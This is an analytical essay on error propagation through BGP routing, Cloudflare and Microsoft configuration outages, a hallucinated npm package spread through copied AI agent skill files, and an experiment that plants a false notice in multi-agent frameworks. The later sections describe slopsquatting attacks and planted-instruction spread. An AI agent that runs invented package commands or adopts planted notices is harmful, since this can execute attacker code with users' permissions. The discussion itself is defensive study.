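The path that Verizon received in 2019 contained Cloudflare, Level 3, DQE and Allegheny, so N was 4. As a tier 1 network, Level 3 has no providers. If it had signed a record stating this, the record would have ruled out DQE as its provider, and the climb would have ended at Level 3, with U = 2. Since 2 is less than 4, Verizon would have rejected the route with only that record and a router able to check it.

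In 2026, Lumen received a route whose path contained two networks, Meta and Cloudflare. If Meta had signed a list of its providers that left out Cloudflare, the route would have been invalid. Without a record from Meta, the result would have been "unknown", and the ASPA draft recommends treating unknown routes the same as valid ones. Anything stricter would cut off most of the internet. In *ASPA*, Bruijnzeels (2026) examined about 700,000 distinct paths and found that the records covered no part of 93.7% of them.

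ASPA also can't stop a network from starting a leak, because routers use it to check the routes they receive. Its designers therefore recommend using it with the roles of RFC 9234. Zhang and Herdes show in *ASPA* that a provider can still deceive its own customers by inventing a link to another network, because the records list providers but not peers.

A record that leaves out a provider causes the opposite problem, because the check then rejects a good route. Bruijnzeels describes a case from the temporary network at a conference of RIPE, the European operators' community. The conference's internet provider had left one network off its signed list of providers because it considered that network a peer. But the network was carrying the provider's IPv6 traffic to the rest of the internet, so the check classified the path as a leak. The provider fixed the problem by adding the missing network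 to the list.

Adoption is growing quickly from a very low level. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that the number of networks with such a record rose during 2025 from 87 to 556, about 0.5% of all networks. It had reached 4,136 by 16 November 2026, according to *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026). Far fewer networks can check the records. In June, Bruijnzeels listed only three router programs with support and a fourth in testing, and gave only a question mark for the number of networks that check paths.

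An older scheme, BGPsec, has every network sign the path as it passes a route on. The signatures can prove that an announcement travelled the listed path, but Azimov and colleagues point out that BGPsec does not detect leaks. It would not have caught the 2026 leak, because the path was genuine at every step.

### Origin, permission and truth among agents

A message between agents can go wrong in the same ways. Suppose the supplier's invoice for €14,500 covers ten different products. An agent divides the total by ten and saves ten prices of €1,450, each labelled "source: supplier", although the supplier never quoted any of them. Another agent that needs the price of a chair will probably use the chair's entry rather than the invoice total, because the entry is more specific. The label makes the invented price look official because it names the real author of the invoice, as the leaked paths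 named Cloudflare. A signature on the invoice would help only if the second agent compared the entry with the signed invoice.

Now suppose the supplier does quote a price for the chair, as a special offer to the furniture company alone, and an assistant includes it in a message to a rival supplier's agent. The source and the price are both correct, but the assistant had no permission to pass the price on. The company could mark the offer as confidential, but an agent that summarises it might drop the mark, and the next agent couldn't tell that there had been one. Provenance for agents therefore has to cover who may receive an item as well as who wrote it.

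A message with a known author and a permitted route can still be false, because the supplier may have misprinted the price. BGP has the same limit. Servillo and colleagues note that every path validation method, including ASPA, checks what networks announce, not where their traffic goes.

Networks have been slow to adopt these defences, in large part because much of the benefit goes to others. Verizon's own users suffered in 2019, but most of the 2,400 affected networks belonged to other companies, which had no say in how Verizon filtered its customers' routes. Servillo and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which each network bears its own costs but the benefits are shared. They cite an estimate that deploying ASPA at a few well-placed networks could cut the number of networks affected by leaks by up to 96%, so universal adoption would not be necessary, but the large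 networks in the middle would have to act.

A company that runs all its own agents can require them to keep such marks. Companies have less incentive to mark the provisional figures they share with other companies, because the marks mostly protect the recipients' agents.

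## Configuration files pushed to every machine at once

A route leak passes from one network to the next, so a network along the way can stop it. A configuration file, which contains settings or data that a program reads while running, usually takes a shorter path. A company with thousands of machines may send a new version to all of them within seconds, so an error in the file reaches every machine in one step, even if no machine passes it on.

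On 18 November 2025, one such file caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

### From a permission change to a crash

Many websites use Cloudflare to recognise bots, programs that visit a site automatically. A machine-learning model scores every request, and each site decides which scores to block. The model bases its score on traits of the request, called features, and reads the list of them from a file. Cloudflare generated a new version of this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because bot operators change their methods quickly.

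The list came from a database spread over many machines. The machines stored the data in a section called "r0", and a second section called "default" presented the pieces as single tables. The program that built the feature file requested one table's columns without specifying a section. This had always worked because the program's account could see table descriptions only in "default".

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions so that accounts could see the descriptions in r0 as well. The accounts could already read the data there, and the change was part of an effort to keep one user's bad query from affecting others. But the program's request now returned columns from both sections, and the duplicates went into the file as extra features. The database returned accurate and complete results, but the programmers had not limited the request to one section.

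Every request to a Cloudflare customer's website passes through a program called a proxy. To save time, the proxy reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features. This seemed enough because the model used about 60, but the new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although going from 60 features to 200 would more than triple it.) The code that checked the limit correctly reported an error, but the code that received the error didn't handle it, so the proxy crashed and visitors saw an error page.

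| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two internal services around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers concentrate on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new files |
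| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services are working again |

### Good and bad files in turn

An automated test detected the outage within three minutes, but the engineers needed about two hours to trace it to the feature file, partly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, and a file was bad only if the request for its contents reached a part of the database that already had them. A good file could therefore restore the network for five minutes before a bad one broke it again. Once the whole database had the new permissions, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

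An internal fault rarely comes and goes like this, so the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently faced several very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also happened to fail at the same time, and some engineers took this as a sign that someone was attacking both the page and Cloudflare's own network. Others spent the first hour and a half working on a storage service that was returning errors only because it depended on the proxy.

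The permissions were introduced through a staged release, in which a change goes to a few machines first and to more only if those stay healthy. The database machines stayed healthy, but the harm appeared in the proxies, which received the database's output all at once. Staging a change in one system gives little protection if a second system immediately distributes the results everywhere, and in this case the staging also made the cause harder to find.

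### Why nobody checked the file

Companies like Cloudflare expect some customer input to be malformed or malicious, so they check it before using it. The feature file came from Cloudflare's own database, and the proxy's code was written on the assumption that the file would be valid. The first repair on Cloudflare's list was to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks users' input.

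The same assumption caused another outage on 5 December. While protecting customers against a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare changed the configuration of an internal security tool. The proxy's code then tried to use an object that didn't exist. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the outage affected 28% of the applications behind the company's network for about 25 minutes.

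On 18 November, the engineers stopped the creation of new files before restoring an earlier one, because a new bad file could otherwise have replaced it within five minutes. They tested the earlier file, put it into the distribution queue by hand and forced the proxies to restart.

Some of Cloudflare's own tools depended on the network they were meant to repair, as BBN's had in 1980. Its security systems kept some staff from reaching the tools they needed. Customers had trouble logging in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page used a Cloudflare test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. When the proxies recovered, so many people tried to log in that the control panel slowed down again until about 15:30.

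### Loud and silent failure

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, so the same file reached both. The new version crashed and returned error pages. The old version kept running but could no longer calculate bot scores, and gave every request a score of zero.

On Cloudflare's scale, a low score means that a request probably comes from a bot. A shop on the old proxy that blocked every request scoring below 30 would have turned away all its human visitors along with the bots, because its rule treated requests that the model failed to score the same as requests that scored badly. Sites that did not use bot scores would not have been affected.

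The silent failure did less damage overall. At 13:05, Cloudflare moved two internal services to an earlier version of the proxy because the effects there were milder. But error pages are easy to count, and an automated test found them almost immediately. If every customer had still been using the old proxy, Cloudflare might have learned of the problem from shops that had stopped getting customers. A silent failure also lets other programs act on the wrong output, as the shop's blocking rule would have done.

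A better design would have kept traffic flowing and raised an alarm. Cloudflare concluded that the proxy should have fallen back on a safe set of default features when it couldn't read the file. Failing that, it should have given requests a score that let them through when the bot module crashed.

### Releasing configuration in stages

Cloudflare had long released new software in stages. Its own employees received a new version first, followed by a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. If something went wrong, an automated system restored the previous version. Configuration changes skipped all this and reached 90% of servers within seconds. That speed was useful against a new attack, but Cloudflare found it was rarely necessary.

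In December 2025, the company began a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" to apply the same caution to configuration, and on 1 May 2026 it announced that the programme was complete. A new system, Snapstone, bundles configuration changes into packages and releases them in stages. Each service's team must choose health signals and decide in advance what to do if they worsen. These signals are measurements, such as the error rate, that show whether a release is working. When one crosses its limit, the system automatically stops the release and restores the previous configuration.

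The benefit of staging depends on the size of the first stage and the time it takes to detect a fault. If a fraction f of traffic receives a faulty file and the signals take t minutes to reveal it, the damage is roughly equal to

f × t

minutes of a complete outage. With 1% of traffic and ten minutes, that is 0.1 minutes, or six seconds. But a fault that affects one request in a million may not appear at all in a small first stage. Cloudflare therefore lets teams set their own waiting times and limits, and some accept more false alarms in return for catching smaller problems.

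Staging also makes releases overlap. In one week in April, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the system that runs its customers' programs, or about one every three hours. New releases often began before earlier ones had reached the whole network. If something breaks, engineers have to work out which of several changes caused it.

Cloudflare calls the other main repair "fail stale". If a machine can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. If it has none, the service either lets traffic through unchecked or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. Cloudflare chose to let traffic through for bot detection, but blocking would usually be safer for a service that controls who can log in to a company's systems.

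Cloudflare says the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. That is plausible, because the file crashed the proxy and crashes are easy to detect. A readable file with 60 wrong features would be harder to catch, because the machines would load it without an error and nothing would trigger a return to the old one.

Asana, which makes project-management software, also adopted staged configuration releases after similar failures in February 2025, according to ThousandEyes' *The Top Internet Outages of 2025*. A configuration change overloaded the servers' logs and made the servers restart. The company reversed the change but had a similar outage the next day.

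The best-known case came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to the Windows computers running its software. The file made Windows crash, and Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines crashed again whenever they started, so people had to repair them one at a time. Customers had been able to delay new versions of the software, but not data files like this one. CrowdStrike then began releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when to accept them. The choice of health signal also matters. Researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the company Benocs, writing for the Internet Society, found that traffic fell by about 8.5% at one of four European internet providers, with no similar drop at the other three. A monitor that measured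 only total traffic could therefore have missed the outage.

### An outage caused by the repairs

Cloudflare was still working on its programme when one of the programme's changes caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses and have Cloudflare announce them to other networks. When a customer wanted to end this arrangement, an employee used to remove the block by hand. The programme aimed to replace risky manual work, so engineers wrote an automated task that regularly requested a list of blocks awaiting deletion and deleted them.

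As Tuber and Trumic explain, the request named a filter, "pending_delete", but gave it no value. The server ignored the empty filter and returned every customer's block. The task then began deleting all the blocks, along with the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services.

Cloudflare had reviewed and tested the code, but the tests followed the steps a customer would take to remove a block and didn't cover the task running by itself. The test data also wasn't realistic enough to reveal the mistake. The release was complete at 17:46, and the task first ran ten minutes later. Even a staged release would probably have looked healthy, because the faulty part had not yet run.

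The task went through the list gradually, which limited the damage. In 50 minutes it withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks. At that rate it would have withdrawn all of them in about three and a quarter hours. Engineers noticed failures on one of Cloudflare's own websites after 17 minutes and stopped the task at 18:46.

Stopping the task did not restore the blocks. Many customers could announce theirs again through the control panel, and by about 20:20 Cloudflare had restored some 800. The other 300 or so had also lost their settings, so engineers had to send those settings to every machine again. The last blocks returned at 23:03. Restoring the previous version of a program does not restore data that the faulty version deleted, so a company also needs a recent good copy of the data and a quick way to put it back.

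The outage was not a fair test of the finished programme, because changes to the address database still took effect across the network immediately, and Cloudflare was still building the system that would release them in stages. It also planned to keep copies of the database that it could restore almost instantly, and to add a circuit breaker that would stop unusually fast or widespread deletions. But the outage did expose a risk in the programme itself, because every safety improvement is a change that can have faults of its own. The permission change that started the November outage was also a safety improvement.

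### A fault that waited three months

Staged release works if a fault appears while the change is still confined to a few machines. Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 began with a fault that took more than three months to appear.

In July, Microsoft updated the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its package of email and office services. The update contained a defect that made processes on a server wait for one another under heavy load, until the server ran out of processing power and memory. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that Microsoft's load tests focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. The update then ran worldwide without trouble, so an operator watching health signals would have seen no reason to reverse it.

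According to Microsoft's final report (2026), three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November: maintenance had removed nearly 14% of capacity, Teams chat traffic had moved to the gateways that handled email, and North America was at its busiest time of day. For the same total traffic, the lost capacity meant each remaining server would have had to carry about 16% more than usual (1/0.86 = 1.16). Microsoft considered all three conditions within normal limits, and the servers would have coped without the defect.

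Automatic failover then made the outage worse. It moved traffic from failed servers to working ones, which helps when only one machine has broken down. Here every machine had the same defect, and the extra traffic triggered it in the next ones. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that 14 minutes after traffic began to fall, half of the 32 worst-hit locations were handling less than half their normal load. More than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding.

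The defect itself did not spread in November, because Microsoft had installed it everywhere in July. What spread was the overload that triggered it.

Users' devices also prolonged the outage by repeatedly trying to reconnect. Connection attempts rose as much as 68% above the expected level while responses fell by about 73%, and servers that came back online were immediately overwhelmed. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the effects of the original problem are enough to sustain it after the trigger is gone.

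Microsoft's usual methods for reversing a change couldn't quickly undo one that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour and apply it to groups of servers in turn. Developing and installing it took about 15 hours, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) reports that traffic took almost 18 hours to begin returning to normal. Microsoft's final report, as summarised in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), gives nearly 24 hours from the first effects on customers to the last.

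Watching each stage for longer would have helped only a little. Suppose the conditions that trigger a defect have a probability d of occurring on any given day. The chance of seeing them at least once in T days is

1 − (1 − d)^T

A condition that occurs on one day in a hundred has about a 7% chance of occurring during a week of watching. An operator who wanted a 90% chance of seeing it would have to watch for 230 days. If a defect appears only when the whole network is busy, a few test machines with normal traffic may never reveal it.

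It is better to create the conditions deliberately, by testing the newest machines at peak load with part of the capacity missing. An operator could also keep some servers on the old version. But if those servers made up a fifth of the network and the rest failed, failover could send them five times their normal traffic. They would then collapse even without a defect, unless the operator had limited how much traffic each server could accept.

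### Files and tools that every agent reads

Agents also depend on shared files and tools. A company may write an instruction file that all its agents read before starting a task, with rules about suppliers, prices and approvals. It may also give them a common tool for checking stock. In both cases, a single source reaches every agent, and the agents are likely to trust it because it comes from the company.

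Say the furniture company's stock tool returns 0 when it can't reach the warehouse database. Every agent that checks the number of chairs will conclude that there are none and may order more. Cloudflare's old proxy failed in the same way, because a missing answer looked like a real one. The tool should return an error, or the last known number with its date. An agent that reads "140 chairs, as of yesterday" can decide whether that figure is good enough.

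A mistake in the instruction file is harder to detect. Suppose an employee adds a line saying that suppliers' prices include sales tax when they don't, and 200 agents read the file. If each agent adopts the line with probability 0.9, about 180 of them will write budgets that are too low. This happens in a single round, even if the reproduction number is zero.

No agent crashes, and the budgets look normal. The company could release the new file to ten agents first, but it would need a health signal that responds to wrong budgets, such as the share that employees correct. Suppose that share is normally 2%, and the new line raises it to only 4% because few employees recalculate the tax. If the ten agents write 200 budgets, the company should expect about eight corrections instead of four. However, a harmless file would also produce eight or more by chance about 5% of the time. If the company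 stopped every release that reached eight corrections, it would still miss nearly half of the releases this harmful.

A test budget with a known total would reveal the tax error at once, but only if the test included tax. Microsoft's load tests and Cloudflare's test data both failed because of similar omissions.

After restoring the previous version of the file, someone would still have to restart the agents that had read the faulty one, as Cloudflare restarted its proxies, and correct the budgets those agents had finished.

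## An invented package name copied by AI coding agents

The furniture company can correct its instruction file for every agent because it controls the only copy. But programmers who use AI coding agents often share instruction files publicly, and other people copy them into their own projects. In October 2025, one shared collection included an instruction for agents to run a program called react-codeshift, which did not exist. Three months later, the instruction was in 237 public projects.

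### Skill files

Programmers call these files skills. A skill is a folder with a text file, SKILL.md, that contains a name, a short description and instructions for one kind of task, such as updating old code. An agent loads the instructions when the description seems to match its task. It can then run any commands in them with its user's permissions.

Anthropic introduced the skill file format in October 2025. In July 2026, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, in *GitSkills*, counted about 3.8 million skill files on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found that 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file. Skills have no central registry, so people reuse them by copying the folder. A skill can therefore last as long as an entry in shared memory, but each project has its own copy, so correcting one doesn't change the others.

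### From one commit to 237 repositories

Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, describes the react-codeshift case in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. Eriksen was searching public code for commands that named packages nobody had published. A package is ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, and the npx command downloads a package from it and runs it in one step.

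The invented name, react-codeshift, resembles the names of two real packages, jscodeshift, which rewrites JavaScript code automatically, and react-codemod, which contains rewriting rules for React. Eriksen concluded that a language model had combined the two. He traced the invented name to a single commit, a saved set of changes, in a GitHub project called wshobson/agents. The commit, dated 17 October 2025, added 47 skills that a model had written, apparently without human review. At least two of them told agents to run react-codeshift.

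A careful reader could have noticed the mistake from the file alone. In the copy on SkillsCat's *react-modernization* page, the instructions install the real jscodeshift, but the next command runs react-codeshift.

By 14 January 2026, the command was in 237 GitHub repositories. About 100 were forks, which are copies of a whole repository, with the skill still in its original place. One user had copied the skill into more than 30 repositories. A few people had moved it to different folders, and someone had translated it into Japanese. One copy used bunx, an alternative to npx, to run the same non-existent package. Searching for the package name alone would find that copy, but the search Eriksen recommends, "npx react-codeshift", would not.

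Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow", because most copies were direct forks and none was in a major project. A repository can contain the skill without an agent ever having used it, and many owners may never have opened it. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reconstructs how skills were copied across GitHub and finds that people usually copy whole collections rather than single skills.

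The absence of well-known projects is less reassuring than it sounds, because Seddik found that a repository's stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, are almost unrelated to how often others copy skills from it.

### Twelve downloads

On 14 January, Eriksen registered the name on npm with an empty package so that nobody could publish a harmful one under it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. A newly claimed name normally gets 60 to 100 downloads at first, from security scanners and servers that copy the registry, and none afterwards. Eriksen therefore attributed the 12 later downloads to agents following the skill.

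The downloads could have had other causes. In *numeric precision matters*, a 2014 explanation of its download statistics, npm wrote that it counted every package file it delivered, including those requested by robots. Mirrors usually fetch a new version on the day it appears, but one could have fetched it late. Automated build machines normally keep a copy of a package, but disposable ones start empty and fetch it again for each job. A person could also have run the command by hand.

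The comparison with other newly claimed names is fair evidence that someone or something was using this one. It doesn't show whether the downloads came from agents, people or scheduled jobs, and a single disposable machine could have made several of the 12. The figures exclude attempts before 14 January because npm had no file to deliver.

Eriksen found no harm to anyone. Aikido sells security products, so it has an interest in such threats looking serious. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, a later article for the company, Durnas states as fact that agents made the downloads, but the numbers are not enough to show this.

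An attacker who had registered the name first could still have run code on the machine of anyone who installed the package. Before installing an unfamiliar package, npx prompts for confirmation, but Eriksen expects agents and most people to agree.

### Checks before and after copying

Looking up the name on npm before the commit would have prevented the episode, because npm had no such package. The same lookup became useless on 14 January, when Eriksen published a package under that name. An attacker's package would have passed it too. Anyone checking the name after that date therefore has to find out who published the package and when, as Durnas recommends.

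If people had reviewed skills as carefully as code, a reviewer could have run the command and seen it fail. People tend to skip this review because a skill looks like documentation. Nesbitt (2026), in *AI vs Package Management*, points out that one SKILL.md file is a package description, a manual and a set of instructions that an agent will carry out.

Nobody can review millions of skills, but almost all copies come from a small number of repositories. Seddik ranked repositories by how likely others were to copy from them, then tested the ranking on later data. Reviewing the top 100 and removing their high-risk skills (those containing programs or risky commands) would have prevented 14.9% of later copying of such skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. A reviewer looking for high-risk skills would still have to check each package name.

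Agents can also refuse a suspicious name themselves. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), researchers asked a coding model to use ten invented packages. It tried to install only one under the requested name, and a separate detector caught that one. For six others it chose real packages, and for the remaining three it proposed similar names that the researchers also considered invented or suspicious. An agent might be less careful with a command in a skill that its user has deliberately installed.

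Correcting or deleting a skill does not change the copies people have already made. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), a security audit dated 16 February, quotes the skill with the real jscodeshift in the command, so someone had corrected the source by then. The copy on SkillsCat still had the invented name in July. Seddik found that only 20.9% of copies follow a later edit of their source. At that rate, the correction would have reached about 50 of the 237 repositories.

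If each copy had linked to its source, the source's owner would at least have known whom to tell. The directory skills.sh labels one copy, on its *react-modernization* page, "Originally from wshobson/agents". Such labels are not reliable everywhere. Nesbitt found that on ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, publishers may leave the source blank and nobody verifies what they enter.

Seddik recommends replacing copies with references to a particular version of the original. A project owner could then accept the corrected version without searching for the faulty line. If projects always loaded the newest version automatically, they would receive the correction at once, but they would also receive the next mistake at once, as with Cloudflare's configuration files.

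### The same mistake without a copy

Even if every owner deleted the command, a model could invent the name again, as happened with an earlier package, huggingface-cli. According to Durnas, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed in early 2024 that models kept recommending this non-existent package, and registered an empty package under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had also copied the faulty installation command into one of its public repositories, so the name was spreading by copying as well.

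Durnas cites a study of 16 older models in which 38% of the invented package names combined two real ones, as react-codeshift does. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) reports tests of older models in which researchers ran the same prompts ten times, and 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

Newer models still make these mistakes. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from four companies, then checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the references were to packages that did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of these names from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name.

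The study could not have counted react-codeshift as invented, because Churilov excluded names that already existed. Eriksen had registered the name in January, before Churilov collected the answers in April 2026. Nobody has shown that models still produce it.

Models also repeat mistakes about where to find software. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe "HalluSquatting", in which an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and waits for agents to fetch it. They tested GitHub repository addresses and skill names. A GitHub address includes the owner's name, which users often leave out when they ask an agent to download a project. When asked for the download command, six models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of attempts for ten projects from 2025, but in 0.9% for five projects from 2013 to 2018. The older addresses had probably been in the models'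 training data.

Spira and colleagues also asked an assistant to install one popular skill, ten times on each of four models. In 38 of the 40 attempts, it dropped the same word from the skill's name, leaving a name that nobody had registered. The researchers blamed the marketplace's installation guide, which the assistant reads before every installation. The guide uses the dropped word so often that the models seem to treat it as filler.

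Looking up the address prevents most of these errors. In one set of tests by Spira and colleagues, the coding assistant Cursor gave the correct address 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first and 0.9% of the time when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of cases. Searching failed about half the time for one project whose name was easily confused with another.

Independent mistakes add to those that spread by copying. Suppose models put a wrong name into s new projects each week, and the reproduction number R for copying between projects is below 1. Each new mistake then affects an average of 1/(1 − R) projects, so the total for a week's mistakes is

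s / (1 − R)

With two new mistakes a week and R = 0.8, the total is 10. Preventing all copying would reduce R to 0, but two projects a week would still get the wrong name. Recall can withdraw each week's copies, but it has to be repeated the following week.

### Registering or blocking the name

Eriksen's empty package protected all 237 repositories without anyone editing a file. It also protects any project in which a model later invents the same name. Registries can block names in the same way. When npm removes a malicious package, it often leaves a harmless placeholder under the name. Churilov found 13 such placeholders among the npm names that the five models suggested, so the blocks were still useful after npm had removed the malware.

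The block has to be permanent, because agents may still request a malicious skill's name after the skill is deleted, and another attacker could then claim that name. On ClawHub, anyone can claim a deleted skill's name after 90 days, according to Nesbitt, who recommends never releasing it.

Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms register likely mistaken names in advance and redirect them to the right project. ClawHub replied that it was considering reserving high-risk names and requiring agents to search before they install. GitHub replied that the risk came from the behaviour of models and agents, and that letting people create repositories under available names was normal.

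Blocking every invented name would be a large task. The five models in Churilov's study produced 2,282 of them, and in about six months people registered only 25, at least one with malware. The 104 names that all five models invented would be a sensible place to start, because an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model in the study. Registries already block some of these. The security team of PyPI, the main Python registry, reviewed an earlier version of the list with more than 100 Python names and reported that an outsider could register 41 of them.

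A placeholder package makes the mistake harmless but doesn't correct it. An agent that runs react-codeshift now gets an empty package, and the old React code stays unchanged. To correct the mistake, someone has to edit the skill or stop the model from writing the name. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes the second approach, checking package names as the model writes its answer.

Most faulty items have no registry where someone could claim them. If the furniture company deletes €1,450 from its store, the next agent to read the smudged invoice may enter the same figure. The company could make the store reject that figure for that invoice, much as BBN made every IMP discard updates from IMP 50, but only after someone discovers the error.

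## One false statement planted in six agent frameworks

Eriksen could count the repositories that contained react-codeshift, but not the agents that had relied on it. Researchers who plant an error themselves can count the agents that adopt it, because they know what to look for and can record every message. In March 2026, one team published such an experiment on six frameworks, which are software toolkits for connecting several agents into one system. The team gave a false statement to one agent in each system, and in five of the six systems every agent came to rely on it.

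### Chains, stars and meshes

The frameworks connect agents in different ways. In a chain, agents such as a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a reviewer work in a fixed order, and each reads what came before. In a star, a manager assigns tasks to workers and collects their results, and the workers communicate mainly through the manager. In a mesh, all the agents read one shared conversation.

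The false statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, like a line left over in old project notes. The researchers added it to the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. They counted an agent as affected only if its output carried the notice forward, and excluded agents that mentioned it to reject it.

| Framework | Arrangement | Agents | Average share affected at the end |
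|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The notice moved down the chains one agent at a time. In LangGraph, the manager passed it to the workers, so it had reached most agents by the second message step. It spread almost as fast in the meshes. The systems included agents assigned to review the others' work, but they did not reliably stop the notice.

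These systems had only three or four agents, so two or three adoptions were enough to reach 100%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far the notice would spread among hundreds. The first agent also had a strong reason to use the notice, since agents normally treat their standing instructions as orders from the operator.

### A mistake by the manager and a mistake by a worker

In the two star systems, all the agents adopted the notice when it started with the manager, but when it started with a worker, the average share of agents that adopted it fell to 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

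Those averages are surprisingly low. One agent in four is already 25%, so either the count left out the worker that had the notice, or that worker often didn't use it. In the second case, part of the gap between managers and workers arose before they had exchanged any messages.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how agents treat each other's messages. A worker treats the manager's message as an assignment, while the manager treats a worker's message as a result to judge and combine with others. At the furniture company, the manager's agent could catch a pricing agent's wrong figure before it reached anyone else, but a wrong figure from the manager's agent would go to everyone as part of their instructions. If the company could check only one agent's output, it should choose the manager's.

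### When an error grows

To predict when an error spreads, the researchers adapted a model of epidemics on networks. It tracks the probability sᵢ that agent i relies on the error. In each round, an agent that reads an affected agent's output adopts the error with probability β, and an affected agent drops it with probability δ.

While few agents are affected, an agent seldom reads two of them in the same round, so the model can simply add up the chances of adoption:

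new sᵢ ≈ (1 − δ) · sᵢ + β · (sum of sⱼ over the agents that i reads)

The first term is the chance that the agent already relied on the error and still does. The second depends on a matrix A, a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 everywhere else.

The spectral radius of this matrix, ρ(A), measures how strongly the network feeds back on itself. It can be found by giving every agent the number 1, then repeatedly replacing each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. ρ(A) is the long-run average factor by which the numbers grow per round. In a mesh of five agents, each agent reads the other four, so every number goes from 1 to 4 to 16, and ρ(A) is 4. In a star with a manager and four workers, the numbers quadruple every two rounds, so ρ(A) is 2.

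The expected number of affected agents therefore grows each round by a factor of about

1 − δ + β · ρ(A)

which is greater than 1 when

β · ρ(A) > δ

The number of affected agents grows if agents adopt the error faster than they drop it. An affected agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average, so the ratio β · ρ(A)/δ corresponds to the reproduction number R, which is fan-out times adoption probability.

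The researchers estimated the constants from groups of five agents, running each arrangement 20 times for five rounds. For the mesh they found β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so β · ρ(A) is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, about 59 times δ. At that rate, one affected agent becomes about 2.5 after one round. Too few unaffected agents then remain for the approximation to hold, but the full model gives about 3.9 affected after two rounds and 4.6 after three. In the actual runs, 98% of the agents were affected at the end.

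Better correction alone could not have prevented this growth, because δ would have to exceed 1.48 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Even an agent that dropped the error after one round would have passed it to more than one other agent on average. To prevent growth with δ at 0.025, β would have to fall below 0.025/4 = 0.00625, or one adoption in 160 readings. Having each agent read only one other, in a ring, would lower ρ(A) to 1, but agents would still have to drop the error more than 37% of the time in each round.

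For these runs, the researchers planted a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as affected if its output contained the codeword. The estimates of β therefore measure the rate at which agents repeat something they have read, which may differ from the rate at which they come to rely on a false statement.

### A chain that should have been safe

The condition's prediction was wrong for a chain of five agents in the same runs. Links in the chain ran in one direction only, so each agent could read only the messages of the agent before it, and the first could read nobody's. In the calculation above, the first agent's number therefore becomes 0 in the first round and the second agent's in the next. After five rounds all the numbers are 0, so ρ(A) is 0. With δ at 0.005, the condition predicts that the codeword will die out, but it reached 92% of the agents.

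The prediction is correct in the long run, because an error can grow indefinitely only in a loop, and a one-way chain has none. But an error at the top can still travel to the bottom, and it then fades only as fast as agents drop it. If agents drop the error at a rate of 0.005 per round, the chance that the first agent still has it takes about 138 rounds to halve, and the experiment lasted five. The error's eventual disappearance therefore doesn't help a team of agents that finishes its work in a few rounds.

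In another version of the chain, each neighbouring pair had a 30% chance of a link back. Any such link would raise ρ(A) to at least 1, so the codeword should have spread more easily. Instead, it reached 82% of the agents, compared with 92% in the chain without these links. The difference may be due to chance, since each version was run only 20 times, but the result doesn't support the condition.

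The condition also cannot explain the gap between managers and workers, because ρ(A) is the same wherever an error starts. The full model does account for the starting position, but in a star of four agents it gives an error at the manager an initial advantage of only √3 (about 1.7 times) over an error at a worker. The measured ratios were 6.3 in CrewAI and 10.3 in LangGraph. The model uses the same β for every link, whereas workers are probably much more likely to adopt a statement from their manager than the manager is to adopt one from a worker.

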